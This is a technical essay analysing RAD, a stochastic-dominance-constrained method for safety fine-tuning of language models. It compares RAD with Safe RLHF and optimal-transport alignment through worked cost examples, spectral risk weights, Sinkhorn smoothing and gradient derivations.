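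We can get the advantages of both by applying the first-order condition only to thresholds of zero and above. B and D would pass, A would fail because of its cost of 60, and E would fail because too many of its responses are unsafe. Restricting the thresholds is already common practice, for a different reason. Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński use a bounded interval in *Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* because their results depend on slack between the two probabilities, which disappears at extreme thresholds as both approach 0 or both approach 1. For safety, starting at zero seems to fit better than either full ordering, provided that zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

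All of these conditions compare the policy with the reference, so if 40% of the reference's responses are unsafe, a policy can satisfy any of them with 40% of its own responses unsafe.

### From economics to optimization

Stochastic dominance began in statistics, with Mann and Whitney's 1947 test of whether one random variable tends to be larger than another and Lehmann's 1955 work on ordered distributions. Economists took it up in the 1960s to study choice under risk. Quirk and Saposnik worked on first-order dominance in 1962, and Hadar and Russell introduced second-order dominance in 1969. Stochastic dominance appealed to economists because they could use it to compare investments without knowing an investor's exact preferences. If one investment dominates another in the first order, everyone who prefers more money to less should choose it. If it dominates in the second order, everyone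 who is also averse to risk should choose it.

For a long time, people used stochastic dominance mainly to compare existing options. *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) made it a constraint in a search for the best option, such as the portfolio with the highest expected return among all those that dominate a benchmark. The paper also showed that a function u takes the place of the Lagrange multiplier λ, so the penalty becomes u(c) instead of λc. When applied to costs, u can be any non-decreasing function for first-order dominance, and it must also be convex for second-order dominance. The penalty can therefore rise steeply in the tail and stay flat elsewhere, whereas Safe RLHF's single λ penalizes every additional point of cost equally.

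First-order constraints are much harder to handle in such problems because the set of allowed choices is not convex, meaning that a blend of two allowed choices may not be allowed. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering*, prove this with an example that has just two equally likely outcomes. Put in terms of cost:

1. The reference costs −1 in one situation and 1 in the other.
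2. One option has exactly these costs and another has them swapped. Both have the same cost distribution as the reference, so both are allowed.
3. Blending the two options half and half gives a cost of 0 in both situations. The blend fails the first-order condition for the same reason as B: its lowest cost is 0, and the reference's is −1.

The blend does satisfy the second-order condition. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that, when all outcomes are equally likely, adding every blend to the first-order set gives exactly the second-order set. In that case, second-order dominance is the tightest convex relaxation of first-order dominance.

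A first-order constraint counts how often costs exceed each threshold, so the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each combination of outcome and threshold. A second-order constraint only adds up how far costs exceed each threshold, which linear programming can do. *Valid Inequalities and Restrictions for Stochastic Programming Problems* (2006) notes this and uses the second-order problem as a relaxation of the first-order one.

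Language models are a different case, because blending two policies is not like blending two portfolios. A portfolio that is half stocks and half bonds earns the average of the two returns in every situation. A policy that flips a coin and answers as one of two policies produces a response from one or the other, never an average response. What gets averaged is the probability of exceeding each threshold:

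P(C > t) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) · 1[c(x, y) > t]

Here p(x) is the probability of prompt x, and the last factor is 1 if the response costs more than t and 0 otherwise. The formula is linear in the policy's probabilities π(y | x), so if two policies meet the first-order condition, a policy that flips a coin to choose between them does too. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) uses this kind of linearity to write a dominance-constrained control problem as a linear program over how often the policy takes each action in each state.

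We can't solve that program for a language model, because the model has far too many possible responses to list and their probabilities depend on its weights in a complicated way. Still, people in finance prefer second-order dominance mainly because its constraint is convex and the first-order constraint isn't, and that reason matters much less here.

### Making the constraints learnable

Older solvers also scale badly. With N sampled outcomes, the linear programs need on the order of N² variables and N³ computation. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, brought both down to roughly N with a method called light-SD, which repeats three steps:

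1. Sample outcomes from the current decision and from the benchmark.
2. Find the thresholds at which the sample violates the constraint, and build the penalty function u from them. For first-order dominance, u is a sum of steps at those thresholds, smoothed so that it has a useful gradient. For second-order dominance, it is a sum of ramps that start there.
3. Take a gradient step on the objective with this penalty included.

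They tested light-SD on a small portfolio problem with a known answer, using eight assets and 22 years of returns. The benchmark was an evenly split portfolio with an expected return of 10.6%. The best portfolio that dominates the benchmark in the second order returns 11.00%, while the best that dominates it in the first order returns 10.65%, so the stricter condition allows almost no improvement. light-SD came within 0.19% of the first-order optimum, but its solution violated the first-order constraint at 5.4% of thresholds. Solving the second-order problem instead produced a solution that violated that constraint at 26.3% of thresholds.

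In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) object to using a fixed benchmark because the constraint can't distinguish between two options that both dominate the benchmark, even if one dominates the other. Their method uses the current solution as the benchmark, searches for a new solution that dominates it by a set margin, and repeats until the search fails. No other option then dominates the final solution by more than the margin. Their proof that this works is for second-order dominance and assumes concavity, which neural networks don't generally satisfy.

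In one test, Cen and colleagues used a reinforcement learning task in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff and sometimes moves in a random direction. The short route runs along the edge, and a detour is safer. They adjusted the task so both routes earned about the same on average. Ordinary policy-gradient training led to more falls than their method, with nearly equal average returns (0.484 and 0.479). Their objection also applies to RAD because it keeps a fixed reference. Among policies that satisfy RAD's constraint, training selects for reward and closeness to the reference, not for safety.

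Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) brought first-order dominance to language-model alignment in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*. They train the model so that the implicit rewards it assigns to preferred responses dominate those it assigns to rejected ones. Since strict dominance is hard to reach, they penalize violations at each quantile.

They take the idea from almost stochastic dominance, which tolerates a small violation. One common version adds up how far the trained policy's quantiles lie above the reference's and divides by the total distance between the two quantile functions in either direction. This ratio is 7.7% for B and 20% for A, so a tolerance of 10% would admit B and exclude A.

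That is the right outcome for these two policies, but the share doesn't depend on where in the distribution the violation occurs. A policy that lowers 999 of every 1,000 costs by 12 points and raises the highest by 1,000 also has a share of 7.7%. The same tolerance that accepts B despite its lack of a few extremely safe responses would therefore accept a policy with a rare catastrophe.

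## The trainable constraint: summed and weighted quantile gaps

Almost stochastic dominance and RAD both relax first-order dominance. Almost stochastic dominance limits how far the trained policy's quantiles can lie above the reference's. RAD sets no such limit, but requires the total amount by which the trained policy's quantiles lie below the reference's, summed over the whole distribution, to be large enough.

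### The improvement gap and the violation gap

Two numbers summarize how the trained policy's quantile function Q differs from the reference's, Q_ref. The improvement gap G adds up the differences where the trained policy has the lower cost, and the violation gap V adds them up where it has the higher cost:

G = ∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q(q))₊ dq

V = ∫₀¹ (Q(q) − Q_ref(q))₊ dq

Here (x)₊ is the larger of x and 0. With ten equally likely costs, we can sort both lists, subtract them rank by rank, add up the positive and negative differences separately, and divide the size of each total by ten. Policy A from the earlier examples has nine costs of −20 and one of 60. The reference's costs minus A's are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 and −40. The positive differences add up to 160 and the only negative one is −40, so G is 16 and V is 4.

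Any number x equals (x)₊ − (−x)₊, and its absolute value equals (x)₊ + (−x)₊. Applying this at every quantile gives two identities:

G − V = ∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq = E[C_ref] − E[C]

G + V = ∫₀¹ |Q_ref(q) − Q(q)| dq = W₁

The difference is the fall in average cost, because the average of the quantiles is the average cost. The sum is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the reference policy's costs would have to move to match the trained policy's.

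The next table adds policies E and H to A, B and D. Policy E, from the discussion of second-order dominance, has costs of −20, −15 and −10 and seven costs of 6. Policy H is a worse version of A, with nine costs of −20 and one of 100.

| Policy | Average cost | G | V | G − V | G + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| B | −12 | 13.1 | 1.1 | 12 | 14.2 |
| D | −12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
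| E | −0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| H | −8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Almost stochastic dominance limits the share V / (G + V), which came to 20% for A and 7.7% for B.

### RAD's constraint

RAD keeps Safe RLHF's objective and replaces the limit on average cost with a minimum for G:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to G ≥ κ

The margin κ is in cost points, and Chittepu and colleagues set it to 10 in their experiments.

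Dominance holds exactly when V is zero, meaning that the trained policy is at least as safe as the reference at every quantile. The formula for G is the mirror image of the one for V, so the two are easy to confuse. If G is zero, the trained policy is at least as harmful as the reference at every quantile, so a positive G shows only that the trained policy is safer at some quantile. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "does not by itself certify" dominance in the direction that safety requires.

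They also write that the constraint "encourages uniform improvement across quantiles", but the identities suggest otherwise. Among policies with the same average cost, G − V is fixed, so any increase in G comes with an equal increase in V. A, B and D all average −12. D lowers every cost by the same amount and has the smallest G of the three, while A, whose worst response has a cost of 60, has the largest.

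Small changes to a policy show the same thing. Lowering a quantile by one point raises G if that quantile is already below the reference's, but doesn't change G if the quantile stays above the reference's. A's worst cost would have to fall from 60 to below 20 before G rose at all, whereas making one of A's safe responses even safer raises G immediately. The complaint against the expected-cost constraint was that it credits both changes equally, but G gives the change to the worst response no credit.

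### Why unweighted RAD is looser than a limit on the average

V is never negative, so G is never smaller than the fall in average cost. Any policy that satisfies the expected-cost constraint with the limit τ set κ points below the reference's average has lowered average cost by at least κ, so its G is at least κ and it also satisfies RAD with the same κ. The RAD paper doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the paper's formulas.

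It also applies to the paper's own experiments, where the reference's average cost was about 0. Chittepu and colleagues therefore matched κ = 10 with τ = −10 for Safe RLHF.

The reverse isn't true, because H has a G of 16, well above 10, but its average cost of −8 fails a limit of −10. Raising H's worst cost from 100 to a million would leave G unchanged, although it would raise the average to almost 100,000. Unweighted RAD with κ = 10 accepts A, B, D and H and rejects only E, even though E's worst response has a cost of 6 and H's has a cost of 100.

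Safe RLHF chooses from a subset of the policies that unweighted RAD allows, so if the best policy under RAD also meets Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, it is the best policy under Safe RLHF too. If training reached the exact optimum, unweighted RAD would therefore produce either the same policy as Safe RLHF or one whose average cost is above Safe RLHF's limit. If an experiment finds unweighted RAD to be safer, the difference must come from how the two methods optimize, because RAD's constraint is no stricter.

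Chittepu and colleagues defend the relaxation by saying that G rises and V falls as training proceeds, with V "typically approaching zero near convergence". If V reaches zero, dominance holds. But G then equals the fall in average cost, so the constraint on G is equivalent to the matching limit on average cost, and any dominance the policy achieves is a by-product of training.

It could be a common by-product. A model that learns to refuse some dangerous requests probably refuses similar ones too, which would lower costs across much of the distribution at once. However, no term in the objective reduces V, and the paper reports only G − V, from which V can't be recovered. The remark about convergence therefore remains untested in print.

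Requiring a minimum G can leave the tail unchanged, even when V is zero. For example, a policy could match the reference except that its two safest costs are 50 points lower, falling from −20 and −15 to −70 and −65. G is then 10 and V is 0, so the policy satisfies both RAD and true dominance, but four of its ten responses are still unsafe and the worst still has a cost of 20.

### Limiting the violation instead

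A constraint closer to dominance would limit V directly, such as V ≤ ε. The reference has V = 0, so it satisfies this constraint without any training. A limit on V alone therefore prevents deterioration but doesn't require improvement. Adding the usual limit on average cost fixes that. With ε = 2 and an average of at most −10, B and D pass while A, E and H fail. With ε = 0, only D passes.

*Alignment via Optimal Transport* (AOT), the 2024 method of Melnyk and colleagues, takes this approach, although it applies dominance to rewards and not to costs. The reward of a response is log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. In the version for unpaired data, one training step has four parts:

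1. Draw a batch of preferred responses and a batch of rejected ones. They can answer different prompts.
2. Compute the reward of every response.
3. Sort each batch by reward and pair the responses by rank, lowest with lowest.
4. Penalize each pair according to how far the preferred response's reward falls short of the rejected one's, and update the model to reduce the total.

A second version, for data with two responses to each prompt, is closer to RAD because it compares the model with a fixed reference. It computes how strongly the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one, and trains the model so that the distribution of this margin dominates the distribution of the reference policy's margin.

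The penalty in step 4 can take several forms, which Melnyk and colleagues compare. One could count the fraction of quantiles that violate dominance, average the size of the violations, or average their squares. Applied to the cost examples, the second of these is V:

| Penalty | A | B | D | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of quantiles in violation | 10% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Average violation (V) | 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.4 | 8 |
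| Average squared violation | 160 | 7.3 | 0 | 19.4 | 640 |

B is worse than H by the first measure, although all of B's responses are safe. The fraction also has no useful gradient, because a slight reduction in a large violation doesn't change it. V is the 1-Wasserstein distance from the trained policy's distribution to the nearest distribution that satisfies dominance. For A, reaching that distribution means lowering the worst cost from 60 to 20, which moves a tenth of the responses by 40 points.

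The choice between V and the squared version matters for rare harm. If one response in 1,000 has a cost score 1,000 points higher than its counterpart's, V is 1, while the average squared violation is 1,000. Melnyk and colleagues note that a penalty on V tends to leave violations at few quantiles, whereas the squared penalty weakens as violations shrink and may leave many small ones, which they consider a drawback. For safety, though, many small violations seem preferable to a few very large ones, at least if the cost score measures severity.

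In practice they got the best results from a logistic penalty, −log σ(β(u − v)), where u and v are the two rewards in a pair and β is a scale they chose. This is a smoothed version of V that never quite reaches zero, so training keeps improving a quantile after it has passed its counterpart, but with decreasing force. RAD's unsmoothed G, by contrast, gives no credit until a quantile passes the reference's.

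AOT works reasonably well as general preference training. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, Merlinite-7B scored 17.1% before training, 31.3% after unpaired AOT, and 27.4% after direct preference optimization, the standard method. Scores rose with batch size, as expected for a method that estimates whole distributions from each batch. None of these tests measured rare harm, so they don't show whether a penalty on violations reduces it.

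### The transport reading of G

AOT can pair responses by rank because of a result in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. One chooses a price for moving a unit of probability from one value to another, and then looks for the plan with the lowest total price. For RAD, let y be a cost under the reference and x a cost under the trained policy. With the price (y − x)₊, moving a cost down by one point has a price of 1 and moving it up is free. The cheapest plan for turning the reference's distribution into the trained policy's has a total price of exactly G:

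G = min over all pairings of E[(y − x)₊]

With the price (x − y)₊, the minimum is V.

For example, suppose the reference has costs of 0 and 10 and the trained policy has costs of −5 and 5. Pairing by rank moves 0 to −5 and 10 to 5, for an average penalty of 5. The crossed pairing moves 0 to 5 with no penalty and 10 to −5 with a penalty of 15, for an average of 7.5. Crossing never lowers the average when the penalty is a convex function of the difference, so pairing by rank is always optimal. This simplification is specific to single-number scores, for which *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) notes that transport problems have closed-form solutions.

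RAD can compute G by sorting, without optimal transport. Chittepu and colleagues use the transport form because it has a standard smoothed version, which they solve with Sinkhorn iterations to obtain gradients.

### Weighting the quantiles

Unweighted RAD counts all quantiles equally, so the safest tenth of responses matters as much as the most harmful. The paper's second main idea is to multiply each gap by a weight w(q), with w never negative and averaging 1 over the quantiles:

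G_w = ∫₀¹ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q(q))₊ dq

V_w is the same with the two quantile functions exchanged, and the constraint becomes G_w ≥ κ. The weights connect RAD to spectral risk measures, the weighted averages of quantiles from the previous section:

ρ_w(C) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced these measures by mixing CVaRs at different levels. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2002, proves that such a weighted average is a coherent risk measure if and only if the weights are never negative, never fall as outcomes get worse, and average 1. Coherence is a set of four requirements, which for costs are:

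- Monotonicity: if one cost is at least as high as another in every situation, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation: adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to the risk.
- Homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of the sum of two costs is at most the sum of their risks.

Subadditivity comes from finance, where combining two portfolios should not create risk that neither had. It also applies to language models when developers score several kinds of harm separately. Suppose privacy leaks add 10 points of cost to 6% of responses, and dangerous instructions add 10 points to a different 6%. Value at risk (VaR) at level 0.9 is the quantile Q(0.9), which is zero for each harm alone because 94% of responses are free of it. For the total cost it is 10, because 12% of responses have one of the harms.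 Two teams could therefore each report zero risk for a product whose total VaR is 10. CVaR at the same level is 6 for each harm and 10 for the total, which does not exceed the sum of 12, as subadditivity requires.

Acerbi summarizes the theorem by saying that a measure is coherent "if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". VaR doesn't meet this condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on anything worse.

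Chittepu and colleagues trained a version of RAD for each of seven weight functions. The last column below gives the fraction of total weight on the most harmful 10% of responses, calculated from the paper's formulas and settings.

| Risk measure | Weight w(q) | Setting | Weight on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | none | 10% |
| VaR | all at q = α | α = 0.9 | 41% after smoothing |
| CVaR | 1 / (1 − α) for q ≥ α, otherwise 0 | α = 0.9 | 100% |
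| Linear | 2q | none | 19% |
| Exponential | λe^(λq) / (e^λ − 1) | λ = 3 | 27% |
| Power | (1 + λ)q^λ | λ = 2 | 27% |
| Wang, as printed | Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + λ) / (1 − Φ(λ)) | λ = 0.7 | 14% |

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and λ here is a degree of risk aversion, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.

The VaR version needs smoothing because no finite sample of responses falls exactly on one quantile. RAD replaces the spike of weight at the 0.9 quantile with a bell curve of bandwidth 0.1. If the bandwidth is a standard deviation, 41% of the weight falls on the worst tenth of responses and another 41% on the next-worst tenth, so this version is a weighted average over the upper quantiles. It still isn't a spectral risk measure, because the weight declines beyond 0.9.

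The choice among the other weights depends on attitude to risk, and coherence alone doesn't make a choice sensible. Dowd and Cotter (2011), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, compared two families of weights that both meet Acerbi's conditions. In the exponential family, which RAD also uses, more risk aversion always gave a higher measured risk. In a family derived from a standard utility function, measured risk for normally distributed losses fell from 1.93 to 0.10 as the risk-aversion parameter rose from 0.1 to 0.9. RAD's power weight is a different function and doesn't have this defect, because a larger λ always moves weight towards the tail.

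Dowd and Cotter also point out that CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail, because it gives every quantile there the same weight. The linear, exponential and power weights keep rising up to the highest quantile, but only to 2, 3.2 and 3 times the uniform weight. If one response in 1,000 becomes 1,000 points more harmful, the average cost rises by 1 point and these three risk measures rise by at most 2, 3.2 and 3 points.

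### The printed Wang weight

The weights in the RAD paper's printed formula for the Wang measure don't average 1. *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* defines the original measure, which changes probabilities and then takes an ordinary average. If a loss exceeds some level with probability u, the measure replaces u with Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ). At λ = 0.7, a 10% chance of exceeding a given cost counts as a 28% chance. For normally distributed losses, the result is the mean plus λ standard deviations.

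To write this as a weighted average of quantiles, one needs the slope of the function that changes the probabilities, as *Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital* (2020) explains for this whole class of measures. For the Wang measure the slope works out to:

w(q) = exp(λΦ⁻¹(q) − λ²/2)

This weight averages exactly 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. The RAD paper's formula uses the probability-changing function where it should use that function's slope. The weight as printed averages Φ(λ/√2) / (1 − Φ(λ)), which is 2.85 at λ = 0.7. This average equals 1 only at λ = 0, where the formula reduces to the linear weight 2q, whereas the true Wang measure at λ = 0 is the mean.

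Rescaling fixes only part of the error, because the printed weight also has a different shape from the true Wang weight. After rescaling, it puts 14% of its total on the worst tenth of responses, compared with 28% for the true Wang weight and 19% for the linear one. A developer who chose the printed version to emphasize the tail would therefore emphasize it less than with the linear weight.

The reported results suggest that the formula was used as printed and is not a misprint. The Wang version's weighted improvement over the fine-tuned model was about 433, three times its unweighted improvement of about 145. For the power and exponential versions, the two numbers were nearly equal. Chittepu and colleagues say they left the weights unnormalized in this evaluation, which doesn't affect comparisons between models under the same weight. But if training also used the unnormalized weight, κ =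 10 required a weighted improvement of only 3.5 points for the Wang version, measured on the scale of the other versions.

### What "universal" control means

The "universal" control in the title of RAD's paper rests on its Proposition 2, which holds for any weight function:

ρ_w(C_ref) − ρ_w(C) = G_w − V_w

The proof given for the average also works with weights. At each quantile, Q_ref − Q equals its positive part minus the positive part of Q − Q_ref. Multiplying by w(q) and integrating shows that the fall in risk equals G_w − V_w. Neither gap can be negative, so risk falls by at most G_w and rises by at most V_w.

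Corollary 3 applies this to the constraint. If G_w ≥ κ, then:

ρ_w(C) ≤ ρ_w(C_ref) − κ + V_w

The chosen risk measure falls by at least κ if V_w is zero, and by some smaller amount if V_w is positive but less than κ. If V_w is larger than κ, the inequality permits the measure to rise.

"Universal" therefore means that every spectral risk measure has its own version of the constraint, defined by its weight. Training a model with one weight doesn't guarantee anything about the others. Dominance controls all the measures at once, as the previous section explained, but the margin κ still applies only to the chosen weight. In the example that reduced only the two lowest costs, the average fell by 10 and CVaR at level 0.9 didn't change.

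Some risk measures can't be expressed by a single weight. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes the spectral measures as the coherent ones that depend only on the distribution and are comonotone, meaning that risks add when two costs always rise and fall together. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) restates Kusuoka's theorem that, without the last condition, a coherent measure can be the highest of many mixtures of CVaRs. A developer who wants a model to be acceptable under several attitudes to risk at once would need such a measure. The entropic risk that TAP uses for agents isn't spectral either. True dominance would keep all of these measures from exceeding the reference's level, whereas weighted RAD handles one weight at a time.

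CVaR weights at level 0.9 look like the obvious remedy for unweighted RAD's tolerance of A and H. With ten equally likely costs, only the worst response counts, and the reference's is 20:

| Policy | Worst cost | G_w | V_w | Satisfies G_w ≥ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | no |
| B | −12 | 32 | 0 | yes |
| D | 8 | 12 | 0 | yes |
| E | 6 | 14 | 0 | yes |
| H | 100 | 0 | 80 | no |

The constraint now rejects both policies with a catastrophic response and accepts B and D. It also accepts E, even though seven of its ten responses are unsafe, because the other 90% of the distribution has no weight. It would even accept a policy if every response had a cost of 10. The exponential and power weights avoid this extreme by keeping some weight on the middle of the distribution.

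The rejection of A and H depends on the tail being a single response. When the tail contains more responses, the weakness of unweighted RAD reappears within it. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses have a cost of −20 and 1% have a cost of 10,000. Nine-tenths of its worst 10% are 40 points below the reference, so G_w is 36 and the policy easily satisfies the constraint, even though V_w is 998 and CVaR rises from 20 to 982.

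A direct limit on CVaR, set 10 points below the reference's, would reject this policy. By Proposition 2, G_w is at least as large as the fall in the risk measure for every weight. Any policy that meets a direct limit on the measure therefore also meets the matching version of RAD, but RAD accepts some policies that fail the direct limit.

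## Updating the model from sampled responses

The improvement gap G compares two whole distributions, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of individual responses. RAD therefore adds a bonus to each response's reward. To calculate the bonus, Chittepu and colleagues smooth the comparison slightly and omit the probability density of the costs, which they can't estimate. The smoothing changes little, but omitting the density makes a response's bonus depend on how its cost ranks among the others and hardly at all on how high the cost is. Chittepu and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but it follows from their published equations.

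### One training step

RAD repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the cost model, and subtract the penalty for drifting from the reference policy from the reward.
3. Pool the costs from all processors and find N quantiles, q₁ ≤ … ≤ q_N, at fixed levels α₁, …, α_N.
4. Compare them with the reference policy's quantiles by solving a smoothed transport problem, and find how much G would rise if each qᵢ fell slightly.
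5. Turn these N sensitivities into a bonus for each response.
6. Update the policy with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.
7. Raise λ if G is below the margin κ, and lower it if G is above, but never past zero.

The quantiles in step 3 approximate the whole cost distribution with N "particles" of equal probability, placed at q₁ to q_N. Pooling across processors helps because the tail contains so few responses. The worst 10% of 64 responses is about six, and adding a second processor with the same batch size doubles that sample.

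Step 6 needs a baseline to define "above average". RAD uses the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, which compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the formula for k responses with scores R₁, …, R_k:

advantage of response j = Rⱼ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} Rᵢ

With two responses, the advantages are R₁ − R₂ and R₂ − R₁. Adding the same number to both scores therefore leaves the update unchanged.

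### The smoothed transport problem

RAD works with the transport form of G, in which only lowering a cost has a price. With N quantiles on each side, the prices form a table:

Mᵢⱼ = (Q_ref(αⱼ) − qᵢ)₊

A transport plan P assigns an amount of probability Pᵢⱼ to each pair, with every row and every column adding up to 1/N. RAD looks for the plan that solves:

minimize Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ − χ · H(P), where H(P) = −Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

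The entropy H(P) is larger when the plan spreads probability over many pairs, and χ sets the weight on this term. Without it, a tiny change in one cost can make the best plan jump from one pairing to another. The gradient of G also changes abruptly wherever a quantile of the trained policy meets the reference's. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, explains that entropy makes the problem smooth and strictly convex, so there is exactly one best plan.

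The Sinkhorn algorithm finds this plan by repeated rescaling. It starts from the table Kᵢⱼ = e^(−Mᵢⱼ/χ), in which expensive pairs have values near zero, and gives each row a factor aᵢ and each column a factor bⱼ. With all factors at 1 to begin with, it alternates between two updates:

aᵢ = (1/N) / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ bⱼ

bⱼ = (1/N) / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ aᵢ

The first update makes every row of the plan Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ Kᵢⱼ bⱼ add up to 1/N. This changes the column totals, which the second update corrects. The two updates repeat until both the row and column totals are right.

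One could find the gradient by differentiating through all these iterations. *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020) uses a shortcut called the envelope theorem: at the best plan, one can calculate the gradient as if the plan were fixed. Applied to RAD's prices, it gives the sensitivity of the smoothed objective to a small fall in qᵢ:

gᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · 1[Q_ref(αⱼ) > qᵢ]

The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so gᵢ is the probability that the plan moves to qᵢ from higher reference costs. Without smoothing, gᵢ is 1/N if qᵢ is below the reference's quantile at the same level and 0 if it is above.

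Chittepu and colleagues set χ to 0.01, which makes the smoothing very light. A plan between two sets of 100 equally weighted particles has entropy between log 100 and 2 log 100, so the smoothed objective is 0.05 to 0.09 below G, a gap that hardly matters when κ is 10.

With such a small χ, though, Sinkhorn may converge slowly or divide by zero, according to *Optimal transport* (2020). It divides by zero for policy D from the earlier examples, whose costs are each 12 points below the reference's. D's lowest cost is −32 and the reference's is −20, so every price in the row for −32 is at least 12 and every entry of K in that row is at most e^(−1200). These entries round to zero in standard double precision, so the first row update divides by zero.

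*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes a version that avoids the problem by working with logarithms. Dividing all transport costs by a common number first would also help, but it would increase the effective smoothing. RAD's implementation notes list the software library, Python Optimal Transport, and the value of χ, but not whether RAD used the logarithmic version or rescaled the costs.

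### From quantiles to a bonus for each response

The sensitivities gᵢ describe what happens to G if the quantiles move. Training also needs to know how the quantiles move when the model's weights change. At the quantile q for level α, the cumulative distribution function satisfies F(q) = α. If a change in the weights raises F at that cost, q has to fall for the equation to keep holding, and the density f(q) determines how far. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights:

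∇F(q) + f(q) · ∇q = 0, so ∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q)

For example, suppose an update moves another 1% of responses to or below the quantile. If each point of cost near the quantile contains 2% of responses, the quantile falls by half a point. If each point contains only 0.2%, as might happen in the tail, the quantile falls by five points.

Sampled responses are enough to estimate the numerator:

∇F(q) = E[1[c(x, y) ≤ q] · ∇log π(y | x)]

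The density is harder to estimate, and RAD leaves it out, using −∇F(q) in place of ∇q. Combining this with the sensitivities gives the paper's Theorem 1, the gradient that RAD follows for a given λ:

E[(r̃(x, y) + λ · Σᵢ gᵢ · 1[c(x, y) ≤ qᵢ]) · ∇log π(y | x)]

Here r̃ is the reward minus the drift penalty, and the sum over i is the response's bonus before multiplication by λ. The sum includes gᵢ for every quantile at or above the response's cost. The weighted versions of RAD multiply each gᵢ by the weight w(αᵢ).

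### What the missing density changes

Chittepu and colleagues justify leaving out the density by citing *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Li, Ruan and Geng trained simulated robots to keep a single quantile of cost below a limit. A density is positive, so leaving out the division by it changes the length of that quantile's gradient but not its direction, and the multiplier λ can make up for the wrong length. In three navigation tasks, the robots stayed within the cost limit in 89% to 95% of episodes, always within two percentage points of the target of 90% or 95%.

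(The formula that Li and colleagues print for ∇F has the wrong sign, and taken literally it would penalize the safer episodes. RAD's version has the right sign.)

Li and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to a sum of many quantiles. The density differs between quantiles, so leaving the densities out changes the quantiles' relative weights as well as the length of the total gradient, and no single λ can correct the relative weights. For normally distributed costs, the density at the median is 15 times the density at the 99% quantile. Moving 1% of responses across the 99% quantile therefore counts 15 times as much in the exact gradient as moving 1% across the median, but the two count equally in RAD's gradient.

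The exact gradient turns out to be a familiar one. Suppose the weights are uniform and the trained policy is below the reference at every level, so each gᵢ is 1/N. About 1/N of the responses lie between neighboring quantiles, so the density there is roughly 1/N divided by the distance between them. Dividing gᵢ by the density therefore gives back that distance:

gᵢ / f(qᵢ) ≈ qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ

A response with cost c receives the sum of all the distances from c up to the highest cost, which is the highest cost minus c. The highest cost is the same for every response, so subtracting the baseline removes it and leaves −c. Multiplied by λ, this is Safe RLHF's penalty. The two match because G equals the fall in average cost when the trained policy is better at every level. So with the exact gradient, unweighted RAD would push the policy the same way as Safe RLHF once every quantile had improved.

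Without the density, the same response collects 1/N from every quantile at or above its cost. Its bonus is the fraction of the batch's quantiles that are at least as high as its own cost, which is a rank. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to produce a response that costs less than a randomly chosen response from the current batch. Here are both bonuses for policy D, with ten quantile levels, λ = 1 and no smoothing:

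| Cost | Exact bonus | RAD's bonus | RAD's bonus if the worst cost is 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −32 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| −27 | 35 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| −22 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| −17 | 25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| −12 (two responses) | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| −7 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8, or 800 in the last column | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

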